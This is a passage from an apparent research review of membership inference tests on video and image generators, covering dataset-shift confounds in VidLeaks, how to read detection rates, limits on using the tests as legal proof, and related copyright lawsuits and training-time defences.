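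Real keyframes from one shot look alike, which would shrink the bonus. The bonus also can't be the main reason for SRF's success, because the gap in length is widest for Mira, where SRF does worst in the query-only setting. Still, a single vector per video need not reflect the difference in length, and Wang and colleagues could remove that difference by cutting every target to the same length.

### What a generator learns from a whole collection

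A blind classifier uses only the videos, so even a perfect one would miss an effect of training on the generator. The generator learns the general look of its training collection, without necessarily learning any particular clip.

Ju and colleagues ran the WebVid-trained and MiraData-trained versions of their architecture on the same prompts, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The WebVid version produced less than half as much movement, scoring 22.36 against 49.47 on a measure that tracks points through the clip and 7.12 against 15.46 on an optical-flow measure. The captions also differed between the two training sets, so the footage may not explain the whole gap, but the choice of training set clearly affected the output.

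A generator trained on WebVid should tend to produce something like stock footage whatever the prompt. Its clips will resemble a target clip from WebVid more than a shaky phone video from YouTube, even if the developer left that WebVid clip out of training. The high score would be a real effect of training on WebVid, but it would be useless for deciding whether a particular clip was a member.

The WebVid watermark is one example of a collection's look that a generator can copy. Yuan and colleagues report that InstructVideo's fine-tuning weakened the watermarks in its output, but they don't claim that it removed them. A faint watermark across a generated frame could make the frame slightly more similar to the watermarked keyframes of any WebVid video. AnimateDiff should be less prone to copying a collection's look because its image layers were never trained on WebVid, though its motion module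 could still learn WebVid's calm movement.

A better control than VideoCLIP would still run the test on a generator. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses this kind of control for models that make predictions from tables. It keeps the same datasets and membership labels but replaces the target model with a "blind" model trained on entirely different data. The blind model never trained on the supposed members, so any success against it must come from differences between the datasets. Only the extra accuracy on the real target counts as a sign of training.

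Wang and colleagues could check their AnimateDiff result by sending the same WebVid and Panda-70M captions to Mira, assuming that its released version trained only on MiraData. With 1,000 videos and five runs each, they would need to generate 5,000 clips. If SRF and TGS still separated the two groups with an AUC near 80%, dataset differences that survive captioning and generation would be enough to explain the AnimateDiff result. If the AUC fell to 50%, training would matter, although the test couldn't show whether AnimateDiff had memorized a clip or learned a style.

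The paired models of Ju and colleagues would work even better, if both sets of weights are available. They share an architecture, so an outsider could compare a WebVid clip's scores on the two.

### Which videos count as InstructVideo's members

InstructVideo has the highest AUCs in VidLeaks, and its membership labels are the hardest to interpret. Wang and colleagues drew its members from WebVid-10M but don't say whether they used random clips from the original training or some of the roughly 900 animal clips from the preference tuning. However, they attribute the blind classifier's higher AUC on InstructVideo than on AnimateDiff to "animal-focused fine-tuning".

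That explanation makes sense only if the members were animal clips, since the blind classifier never sees the generator. If so, the attack had to separate animal videos from assorted YouTube footage. Checking each video for an animal would mostly be enough to do that, so an AUC of 75.27% would mean that the blind classifier was very poor. A generator tuned on 45 species may also draw animals unusually well, which would raise SRF for any animal video, whether or not it was used in training.

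If the members were random WebVid clips instead, the blind classifier had the same task for InstructVideo as for AnimateDiff. The two AUCs should then differ only because of sampling error, not the tuning, and the seven-point gap is small enough to be chance.

VidLeaks doesn't test the untuned base model, so it can't isolate the effect of the tuning. A researcher could do this without any new training, because Yuan and colleagues took every tuning clip from the base model's own training set. With their list, the researcher could compare the tuning clips of mountain goats with other WebVid clips of mountain goats. Both groups were in the original training and carry the watermark, but only one was in the tuning. An AUC well above 50% would show that the tuning added a detectable signal.

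### LoFIT on fine-tuned and pretrained image generators

Image research gives some idea of how much signal remains after careful matching. Cha and colleagues tested LoFIT, their grey-box attack, on some models with heavy exposure to the disputed images and others with light exposure.

LoFIT starts from the training objective, under which the network learns to predict the noise added to an image when given that image's own caption. For a member, moving this prediction towards the one for another caption should therefore improve it little. For a non-member, the network has not been trained on that image and caption, so moving the prediction in another direction may improve it.

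To measure this, the tester mixes the image with known noise $\epsilon$ and reads the network's prediction with the original caption $c_0$. The tester then reads the prediction for the same noisy image with a different caption $c$, which can be empty. This gives an error $r$ and a shift $\delta$:

$$r = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_0) - \epsilon, \qquad \delta = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_0)$$

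The score is the part of the error that points along the shift:

$$v = \frac{\langle r, \delta \rangle}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

A small step towards the other caption's prediction would reduce the error if the score $v$ is negative and increase it if $v$ is positive. In an invented two-dimensional example, the shift is $\delta = (0.3, 0.4)$, which has length 0.5. A member with the error $r = (0.2, -0.1)$ has a score of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and a non-member with the error $r = (-0.4, -0.3)$ has a score of −0.24/0.5 = −0.48. A step of length 0.1 along the shift raises the member's squared error from 0.05 to 0.068 and lowers the non-member's from 0.25 to 0.164.

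The tester averages $v$ over many noise levels, noise draws and captions, and a higher average suggests membership. Earlier tests such as CLiD use the difference between the whole losses under two captions. That difference also includes the length of the shift, which carried almost no information about membership. On the Flickr30k images, the shift's length alone had an AUC of 50.3%, compared with 81.3% for the difference in losses and 93.5% for LoFIT.

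For the fine-tuned models, a difference between datasets can't explain the scores, because Cha and colleagues shuffled each dataset, fine-tuned on one part and kept another as non-members. LoFIT had AUCs of about 90% to 95% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. But the fine-tuning was intensive, with batch sizes and step counts that imply about 32 passes over each Flickr30k image, 102 over each MS-COCO image and 123 over each Pokémon picture.

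In the experiment on ordinary pre-training, which used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the LAION-MI benchmark, LoFIT's AUC was 60.2%, the best of the eight tests compared. It caught 10.1% of members at a 5% false positive rate and needed 384 readings of the noise predictor per image.

That figure comes after a matching step that Dubiński's benchmark did not include. In LAION-MI, members' captions tend to fit their images better than non-members' captions do, perhaps because the non-members' captions were machine-translated. The average CLIP similarity between image and caption was 0.270 for members and 0.241 for non-members. Using this similarity as the score, without any image generator, gave an AUC of 66.8%, higher than any attack achieved after matching. Cha and colleagues then sorted the images into 20 bands of similarity and kept equal numbers of members and non-members in each, which lowered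 the AUC from similarity alone to 50.3%.

They also ran SD-MIA, the black-box attack that rewrites captions, before and after the matching:

| Groups compared | SD-MIA's AUC |
|---|---|
| Members against all 9,578 non-members | 61.1% |
| Members against the 6,400 matched non-members | 57.1% |
| Members against the 3,178 non-members that the matching removed | 69.1% |
| Matched non-members against removed non-members | 63.5% |

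In the last row, Stable Diffusion had trained on neither group, so there was no membership to detect, yet the attack separated the two groups better than it separated members from matched non-members. SD-MIA uses only finished images, as VidLeaks uses only finished clips, so this is the closest available example of a generation-based score responding to the kind of data instead of to training.

Qi and colleagues, who developed SD-MIA, reported an AUC of about 66% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They criticized an earlier evaluation that took members from LAION and non-members from MS-COCO, because the two collections differ in the objects they show and in how densely their captions describe them. VidLeaks uses the same design. Qi and colleagues' own benchmark for closed models pairs LAION images with Flickr photographs released after 1 January 2025, so its results also depend on how well their filters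 removed a difference in age.

Even the 60.2% may partly reflect differences between the datasets rather than membership. The matching equalized only one property, so the stray characters that Das and colleagues found in LAION-MI's captions could remain. The figure could also be too low, because matching may discard some members that the attack would have identified. For a tester who can read the noise predictor and has the original caption, the AUC on ordinary pre-training images is probably near 60%.

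### Video generators that had to be fine-tuned first

Cha and colleagues also tested LoFIT on CogVideoX-2b and Wan2.1, two video generators of the kind that VidLeaks left out for lack of membership labels. To know which clips were members, they first fully fine-tuned both models on clips they had chosen. Members in these tests are therefore clips from the fine-tuning set, and the results don't show whether an outsider could detect the videos that the developers used for training.

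They used two datasets, Anime-Shooter, which holds animation, and OpenVid. The tester had the training captions and read the noise predictor (for Wan2.1, its equivalent) 24 times per video, comparing the caption only with an empty prompt. The table gives the AUC, with the share of members identified at a 5% false positive rate in brackets:

| Model and fine-tuning data | Plain loss | CLiD | LoFIT |
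|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2b, Anime-Shooter | 58.0% (12.2%) | 87.0% (53.0%) | 94.8% (69.2%) |
| CogVideoX-2b, OpenVid | 50.4% (4.4%) | 59.4% (11.4%) | 65.6% (11.6%) |
| Wan2.1, Anime-Shooter | 51.5% (7.2%) | 56.4% (7.4%) | 61.0% (11.2%) |
| Wan2.1, OpenVid | 50.2% (5.6%) | 54.7% (7.2%) | 60.4% (10.5%) |

Only one of the four cases gives a strong result. In the other three, the tester has much more access than a VidLeaks tester, and the model was recently tuned on the members, but the tester catches 10% to 12% of them at a threshold where random guessing would catch 5%. The tuning runs drew 12,800 clips from Anime-Shooter and 256,000 or 448,000 from OpenVid, counting repeats. Cha and colleagues don't give the number of different clips in each tuning set, so it isn't clear how many passes the runs made or how hard these cases were.

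VidLeaks reports an AUC of 82.92% on AnimateDiff, even though its query-only tester has far less access and the generator was trained on each clip far fewer times. The models and scores differ, so the comparison is loose, but distribution shift is the most obvious explanation for the high AUC, and nothing in VidLeaks rules it out.

### A random split of one collection

Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks only on models with a clear division between training and held-out data. For video, that would mean training a generator for the purpose:

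1. Take one collection and remove near-duplicates. Flip a coin for each source video and put all its clips on the same side.
2. Train one generator on the first half and a second, identical generator on the other half.
3. Pick at least 1,000 clips from each half. Describe them all with the same captioning model, and generate five clips per description from each generator.
4. Compute SRF and TGS with settings fixed in advance, and report the AUC and the share of members caught at a 1% false positive rate.

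A tester who trains only the first generator can run the membership game, because the two halves differ only by chance. With 1,000 videos on each side, a useless score would have an AUC within about 2.6 points of 50% in 19 tests out of 20. Training a second generator on the other half makes each video a member for one generator and a non-member for the other. Subtracting one of a video's scores from the other then cancels the effects of its length, movement and caption, and of how common its subject is. Both generators would also have learned the same general style.

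The table lists what could raise the AUC above 50% in each kind of test:

| Test | Differences between the collections | The collection's general style, learned in training | The particular video, learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only the videos | yes | no | no |
| Same videos, generator trained on other data | yes | no | no |
| VidLeaks | yes | yes | yes |
| Random split of one collection | no | no | yes |

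Training a large generator twice would be expensive. AnimateDiff would be a cheaper place to start, because only its motion module and small domain adapter need training. The frozen image layers would be the same in both copies. The experiment would be worth repeating with different amounts of exposure, from a few passes over millions of clips, as in ordinary training, to the 180 or so passes that InstructVideo made over its animal clips. The image results suggest that the AUC would be not far above 50% after a few passes and high after 180.

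If the AUC on the AnimateDiff copies stayed near 80% after only a few passes, Wang and colleagues would be right that ordinary training can be detected from prompts alone. If it fell to 55%, most of the published figure would come from the difference between WebVid and Panda-70M.

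## What a positive result shows

The probability that the developer trained on a flagged video depends on both the test's detection rates and the share of suspected videos the developer used. Detection rates alone aren't enough to estimate it, even if they come from a carefully split collection.

### From a detection rate to a probability

In the query-only tests on AnimateDiff, the attack flagged 12.60% of members and 1% of non-members. Wang and colleagues could find the threshold that gave these rates only because they knew which videos were members. Suppose the rates hold for another 10,000 videos, of which 100 are members. The attack would flag about 13 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so a flagged video would have about an 11% chance of being a member.

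If $\pi$ is the share of members among the candidates, the general formula is

$$P(\text{member} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

The table applies it to the query-only results for all three generators. The last column gives the share of members at which half of the flags are correct.

| Generator | Half are members | One in 10 | One in 100 | One in 1,000 | Share needed for an even chance |
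|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff (12.60% caught) | 93% | 58% | 11% | 1.2% | 7.4% |
| Mira (5.10% caught) | 84% | 36% | 4.9% | 0.5% | 16.4% |
| InstructVideo (62.28% caught) | 98% | 87% | 39% | 5.9% | 1.6% |

Interpreting a positive result requires an estimate, based on evidence other than the test, of how likely the video was to be in the training set. A stock-footage contributor whose clips were on Shutterstock when WebVid's builders collected previews from the site has good reason to suspect that a generator trained on WebVid used them. Someone who posted a birthday video on a small site has much less reason, so the same positive result should convince them much less.

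The figures for AnimateDiff may also be too high. Five false positives among 500 non-members are compatible with an actual false positive rate of 2%, which would reduce the 11% in the table to 6%. If part of the detection rate comes from differences between WebVid and Panda-70M, a flag is even weaker evidence that a video was in the training set.

The tester learns very little from a negative result. On AnimateDiff, the attack misses 87.4% of members, so a video that started with a 50% chance of membership still has a 47% chance after a negative result. On Mira, the chance is still 49%. The exception is InstructVideo, where a negative result lowers the chance to 28%.

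### Testing a thousand videos

A creator who tests a large catalogue will almost certainly see some videos flagged, even if the developer trained on none of them. The table shows the results to expect from testing 1,000 videos on AnimateDiff if the published rates hold.

| Videos the developer used | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% |
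| 50 | 6 | 10 | 40% |
| 500 | 63 | 5 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 126 | 0 | 100% |

The total number of flags is more useful than any single flag. Seventy flags would be very unlikely if the developer had used none of the videos. Sixteen would be only weak evidence that the developer had used any, because chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in 20, even if the videos' scores were independent.

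The creator could also estimate how many videos the developer used by subtracting the ten expected false flags from the total and dividing by 0.116, the difference between the two detection rates. But if the attack wrongly flags 2% of this creator's videos instead of 1%, it will flag about 20 videos even if the developer used none, and the estimate would be 86.

A creator who wants to sue over individual videos needs a much stricter threshold. If the creator tests 1,000 videos and wants to keep the chance of any false accusation at about 5%, the false positive rate must be about 0.005% per video. Measuring that rate directly would take at least 20,000 videos known to be outside the training set.

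### The argument that no threshold is strict enough

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that an owner can't measure the false positive rate for the disputed item at all. They have in mind an owner who wants to convince a third party, such as a judge. Applied to a video, their argument has these steps:

1. The owner must show that the test would be unlikely to flag the video if the developer had not trained on it.
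2. To define that probability, imagine that the developer has collected a training set $D$ that includes the video $x$, and then flips a coin to decide whether to remove $x$ before training. The false positive rate is how often the test flags $x$ when the developer has removed it.
3. An outsider can't measure this rate. They don't know the rest of the training set or the exact training procedure, and retraining a large generator would cost too much.
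4. A rate measured on other videos can't replace it.
5. The owner therefore can't show that a false positive is unlikely, and the developer can plausibly claim that the result is one.

In symbols, with $f$ for the trained model, $T$ for the test score and $S$ for the scores that count as a positive result, the rate in step 2 is

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}\left[\,T(f, x) \in S\,\right]$$

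The probability is over repeated trainings of the model, with the video fixed. VidLeaks instead keeps the model fixed and counts false positives over different videos.

The two rates can be far apart. Suppose that half of the generators that could be trained without the disputed video would score it above the threshold, while every other non-member would always score below the threshold. The tester would measure a false positive rate of zero on the other videos, but the rate for the disputed video would be 50%. Even if the test caught every member, a positive result would only double the odds that the disputed video was in the training set.

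Zhang and colleagues show that this problem disappears if someone picks the target at random from a known set of candidates. If the test flags the ten highest-scoring items out of 1,000, a randomly picked item has at most a 1% chance of a false positive, however the model behaves. The dispute is then about whether the target can be treated as a random pick from the comparison group.

Videos made after the model's training are certainly non-members, but they may differ in subject and style from an older target video. Comparing videos from just before and just after the training cutoff reduces this difference, but limits the test to videos from that period. The comparison can also fail if the developer collected the data long before the stated cutoff, because neither group would then contain training videos. AnimateDiff appeared in 2023, but its developers trained it on an existing dataset,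 so testing footage from the months before its release would probably reveal nothing.

An owner could also compare the published work with unreleased versions, such as the take used in a film with unused takes of the same scene. But publication can influence other material in the training set. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about him. Similarly, a generator could learn a famous scene from parodies and imitations without training on the film itself.

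A positive score also can't prove an individual copyright or licensing claim, according to *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026), because standard tests don't distinguish training on one exact record from training on similar content. This matters most if the similar content is someone else's shot.

The argument rules out using membership tests as proof, but not using them where a false positive does little harm. Zhang and colleagues accept them for measuring privacy in controlled experiments and for shortening a list of items that people will check by other means.

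### Evidence that doesn't need the missing rate

Zhang and colleagues accept random marks, watermarks and the extraction of training data as sound evidence. The ranking rule described above applies to random marks, called canaries. Before publishing anything, the owner creates 1,000 meaningless patterns, picks one at random, adds it to their videos and keeps the others secret. If the generator never trained on the marked footage, the chosen pattern has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. This probability holds if nobody else spreads the pattern and the choice doesn't influence the rest of the training data.

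With a text-to-video generator, the tester can't submit each candidate and read its loss, so they would have to look for the pattern in the generated clips. The encoder might erase a small mark, and the generator might not learn one that appears in only a few videos. AnimateDiff can reproduce the WebVid watermark, but that mark appeared across a dataset of more than ten million clips.

A watermark can also be an invisible statistical signal. For text, the owner can use a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then write with more green words than chance would produce. A model trained on the text may also overuse green words, and a tester can calculate how unlikely that would be if the model had not been trained on it. Zhang and colleagues note that this has worked when as little as 5% of the training text carried the signal. In a dataset the size of WebVid-10M,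 5% would be more than 500,000 clips.

*Harnessing Frequency Spectrum Insights for Image Copyright Protection Against Diffusion Models* (2025) adapts the idea to images. The owner adds a watermark to a set of images before releasing them, then checks whether someone trained or fine-tuned an image generator on them. Canaries and watermarks don't help with videos already online without them.

Extraction means getting the model to reproduce a substantial piece of the disputed work. If the tester tries $|\mathcal{P}|$ prompts and there are $|\mathcal{U}|$ plausible outputs, all about equally likely, the chance of a false positive is at most about $|\mathcal{P}|/|\mathcal{U}|$. With 100 prompts and a billion plausible outputs, the bound is about one in ten million. Nobody can count plausible outputs exactly, but this is why convincing extraction uses short or unrelated prompts and produces a long,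 distinctive match.

In VidLeaks, a captioning model usually writes the prompt from the target video, so the output can resemble the target even if the generator never trained on it. Only a match in details missing from the prompt, such as the position of each puddle on a street, would be strong evidence that it did.

For language models, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) treats extraction as evidence of membership for DeepSeek v1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, whose training data are undisclosed. The researchers first tested the method on models with known training data. They warn that overlap is hard to interpret without negative controls. For a video, one control would be to send the same prompts to a generator that can't have trained on the footage. Extraction will help few owners, however, because generators mainly copy footage that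 appears many times in their training data.

### A language model retrained without the disputed documents

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided the third step of the argument for OLMo 2 1B, an Allen Institute for AI language model whose training data and procedure are public. They reran a late, 50-billion-token stage of its training, replacing about 0.2% of the training chunks with inserted documents and keeping everything else in the same order. The institute's own run then showed how the model behaved without those documents.

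The inserted documents came from 7,814 pairs, matched on source, length and difficulty. A coin flip decided which document in each pair went into training. The main results are for 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, with one document from each pair inserted once. In 85.4% of these pairs, the probability of the text rose more between the two runs for the inserted document than for the other one.

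Even so, they could identify few individual documents. With a single threshold for all sources, they caught 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate, or 8.8% after adjusting for how noisy each document's measurement was. Without the adjustment, a flagged document has a 79% chance of being a member if half the candidates are, 17% if one in 20 is, and 0.8% if one in 500 is.

Even 8.8% is below the 12.60% that VidLeaks reports on AnimateDiff for a tester with far less access. Results for text and video aren't directly comparable, but the gap is another reason to suspect that dataset differences inflated the VidLeaks figure.

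Training on similar documents also had a larger effect than training on the document itself. Research papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted gained 0.0421 in average log-probability per token, because the rerun included many other papers. Inserted papers gained 0.0232 more. An outsider who compared a paper's scores under the new model and an older one, without checking similar papers that nobody had inserted, would mistake the larger effect for evidence of membership.

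An outsider doesn't need the exact comparison run. A model trained on the same data in a different order achieved 92% of the exact run's advantage over guessing, as measured by AUC. For open models, then, the third step describes a practical difficulty more than an impossibility. The step still holds for a service like Veo, because its training data and procedure are secret.

A developer can also make detection harder on purpose, for example by paraphrasing documents before training on them. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, fine-tuned language models on paraphrased text and found that existing membership tests became much weaker, although some signal remained in certain cases. They conclude that the tests are insufficient on their own in copyright disputes. A video developer could crop or mirror clips or rewrite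 their captions. VidLeaks tests compression and lower resolution only on the tester's copy of the video, so it doesn't show how well the attack would work if the developer had altered the training clips or captions.

### Testing a whole collection

An effect too small to show whether one document was in the training data can still show whether a collection was. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs are enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, at a 5% false positive rate. Comparing the average score of 20 members with that of 20 non-members raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.990. They needed 87 pairs when they used a weaker comparison model, a published checkpoint from before the final training stage.

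For video, a filmmaker would similarly need the disputed clips, matched clips that the developer certainly didn't use, and ideally a similar generator trained without the disputed clips. Testing more clips can't compensate for poor matching. Suppose a filmmaker's clips score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average than the reference clips because they show calmer scenes. A test designed to have a 1% false positive rate would then have a rate of about 1.7% for a single clip. If the test averages 100 clips, random variation shrinks by a factor of ten while the difference stays the same, and the false positive rate rises to about 37%.

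Fair-use analysis in US copyright law considers how much of a work someone used, so the size of the share can matter as well as whether it is zero. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, estimate this share for image generators. They treat the scores $s$ in a disputed set as a mixture of member and non-member scores:

$$p_U(s) = \pi\, p_M(s) + (1-\pi)\, p_N(s)$$

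Here $\pi$ is the share that the developer used. They make new non-members by having another image generator paraphrase each disputed picture, instead of finding real ones. This second generator must come from a different family than the one under test, because a model tends to have unusually low loss on pictures from its own family. They also pass the disputed pictures through the second generator's encoder and decoder, so that both sets carry the same processing traces. A statistical procedure then estimates $\pi$.

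On RAR-XXL, one of the five image generators tested, the estimate was off by an average of about six percentage points. Processing 1,000 images took about 42 minutes on one graphics processor. Real non-members gave the smallest errors overall, so the synthetic images are a good but imperfect substitute for them.

The method needs the model's internal scores, which commercial video services don't provide, and Łapacz and colleagues tested it only on images. It also doesn't fully resolve the argument about proof, which Zhang and colleagues apply to whole collections as well as single items. An owner still has to show that the difference between the disputed clips and their substitutes comes from training.

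### How current lawsuits deal with training use

YouTube creators have sued Apple, Amazon, ByteDance, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Runway and Snap over the use of videos to train AI. Several of the suits rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that prohibits bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted work. For these claims, how a company obtained a video can matter more than what its generator learned.

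In June 2026, Amazon asked a Seattle federal court to dismiss a suit by three creators over its video model, Nova Reel (Varona, 2026, *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*). Amazon argued that the creators had failed to link the model to certain datasets, which made their claims "entirely speculative".

A creator can search the published list of source videos for a dataset such as Panda-70M and look for their own. A match shows only that the dataset includes the video. The creator still needs evidence that the company trained on the dataset, which could come from a research paper, a company document or an admission.

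A membership test might help here if it covered many listed clips and compared them with similar unlisted clips from the same channels. The comparison would still need care, because dataset builders don't choose clips at random.

Apple argued instead that YouTube videos are publicly accessible, so downloading them did not necessarily bypass any protection, according to TechCentral.ie's *Lawsuit against Apple over scraping YouTube videos to go ahead*. Judge Richard Seeborg rejected the argument in October 2026, finding that YouTube's technical measures restrict access to the platform and its streaming technology, and that reaching the videos another way can circumvent them. The ruling lets the case proceed but doesn't establish that Apple did anything wrong.

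Earlier that month, another California federal judge let a suit over ByteDance's text-to-video products continue, finding that the creators had plausibly alleged harm and the circumvention of at least some of YouTube's protections (Atkins, 2026, *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*). A New York federal judge then refused to dismiss a similar suit against Runway (Lidgett, November 2026, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*).

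At this stage the creators need plausible allegations, not proof of training. If a case reaches discovery, when the parties must hand over relevant evidence, the creators can ask for training records, which would be far more informative than a membership score.

A copyright holder with download records can pursue a copyright claim without first proving what any model trained on. The adult-film producer Strike 3 Holdings sued Meta, saying it had traced 47 internet addresses to Meta's corporate network and linked them to more than 6,000 downloads of nearly 2,400 films. According to Mondaq's *From Pillow Talk To Court Talk*, Meta objected that Strike 3 hadn't specified which AI models had trained on the footage. In June 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the case proceed because Strike 3 had also claimed that the downloading and sharing themselves infringed its copyright.

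The reported reasoning in the Apple, ByteDance and Meta rulings does not depend on how the models behave. Ertan and colleagues similarly say that a 2025 US ruling on Anthropic's use of books relied on documents and company admissions, without technical analysis of the model. They expect technical evidence to matter more in disputes where developers admit nothing.

European rules treat membership inference mainly as a privacy risk. The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 lists it among the attacks to consider when a developer claims that a model is anonymous, meaning that it doesn't expose the personal data it was trained on. An authority could use a successful attack to question that claim without proving that the developer used any particular person's video.

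The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary describes sources and datasets, not every individual video. Before running a test, a creator could still use it to estimate the probability that their video was in the training data much better than by guessing, which would make a positive membership result more informative.

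### Training-time defences and lost evidence

Developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicates before training, which should make most individual items much harder to detect. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment with text, the share of members detected at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% for research papers inserted once to 14% for those inserted twice, 41% for four times and 79% for eight times. They had only about 100 pairs at each level, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the trend is clear.

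Wang and colleagues suggest removing duplicates from video training data too, but warn that this could reduce the data's variety and the generator's quality. They don't measure either effect. Removing duplicates makes the generator less likely to copy an owner's video, but the developer may still have used the video once, and a membership test is less likely to reveal this.

Differentially private training gives a firmer guarantee. The usual method limits how much each example can change the model at each step, then adds random noise to the combined change. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the cap on detection rates also means that a positive test on a single example can multiply the odds of membership by at most about 2.7. An estimated 50% chance of membership could rise to at most 73%, and a 1% chance to at most 2.7%. The noise can also keep the model from learning useful patterns. Wang and colleagues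 think the method's drawbacks make it impractical for large generators, but they don't measure them.

The guarantee weakens for groups of clips. If an owner has ten clips in the training set and the developer protects each clip separately at $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit on the odds rises to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The guarantee then no longer rules out detecting the group, though a tester may still be unable to do so. Private training could therefore protect someone who appears in one clip while leaving a film studio some chance of detecting the use of its catalogue. A developer could extend the protection to a whole catalogue by treating all of an owner's clips as one example, but that would require knowing who owns each clip and adding more noise.

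Private training weakens canaries and extraction as well as membership tests, because all of them depend on the model retaining something about the work. It doesn't affect download logs or lists of training data, so a regulator could encourage private training and still protect rights holders, as long as developers had to keep those records and produce them in a dispute.
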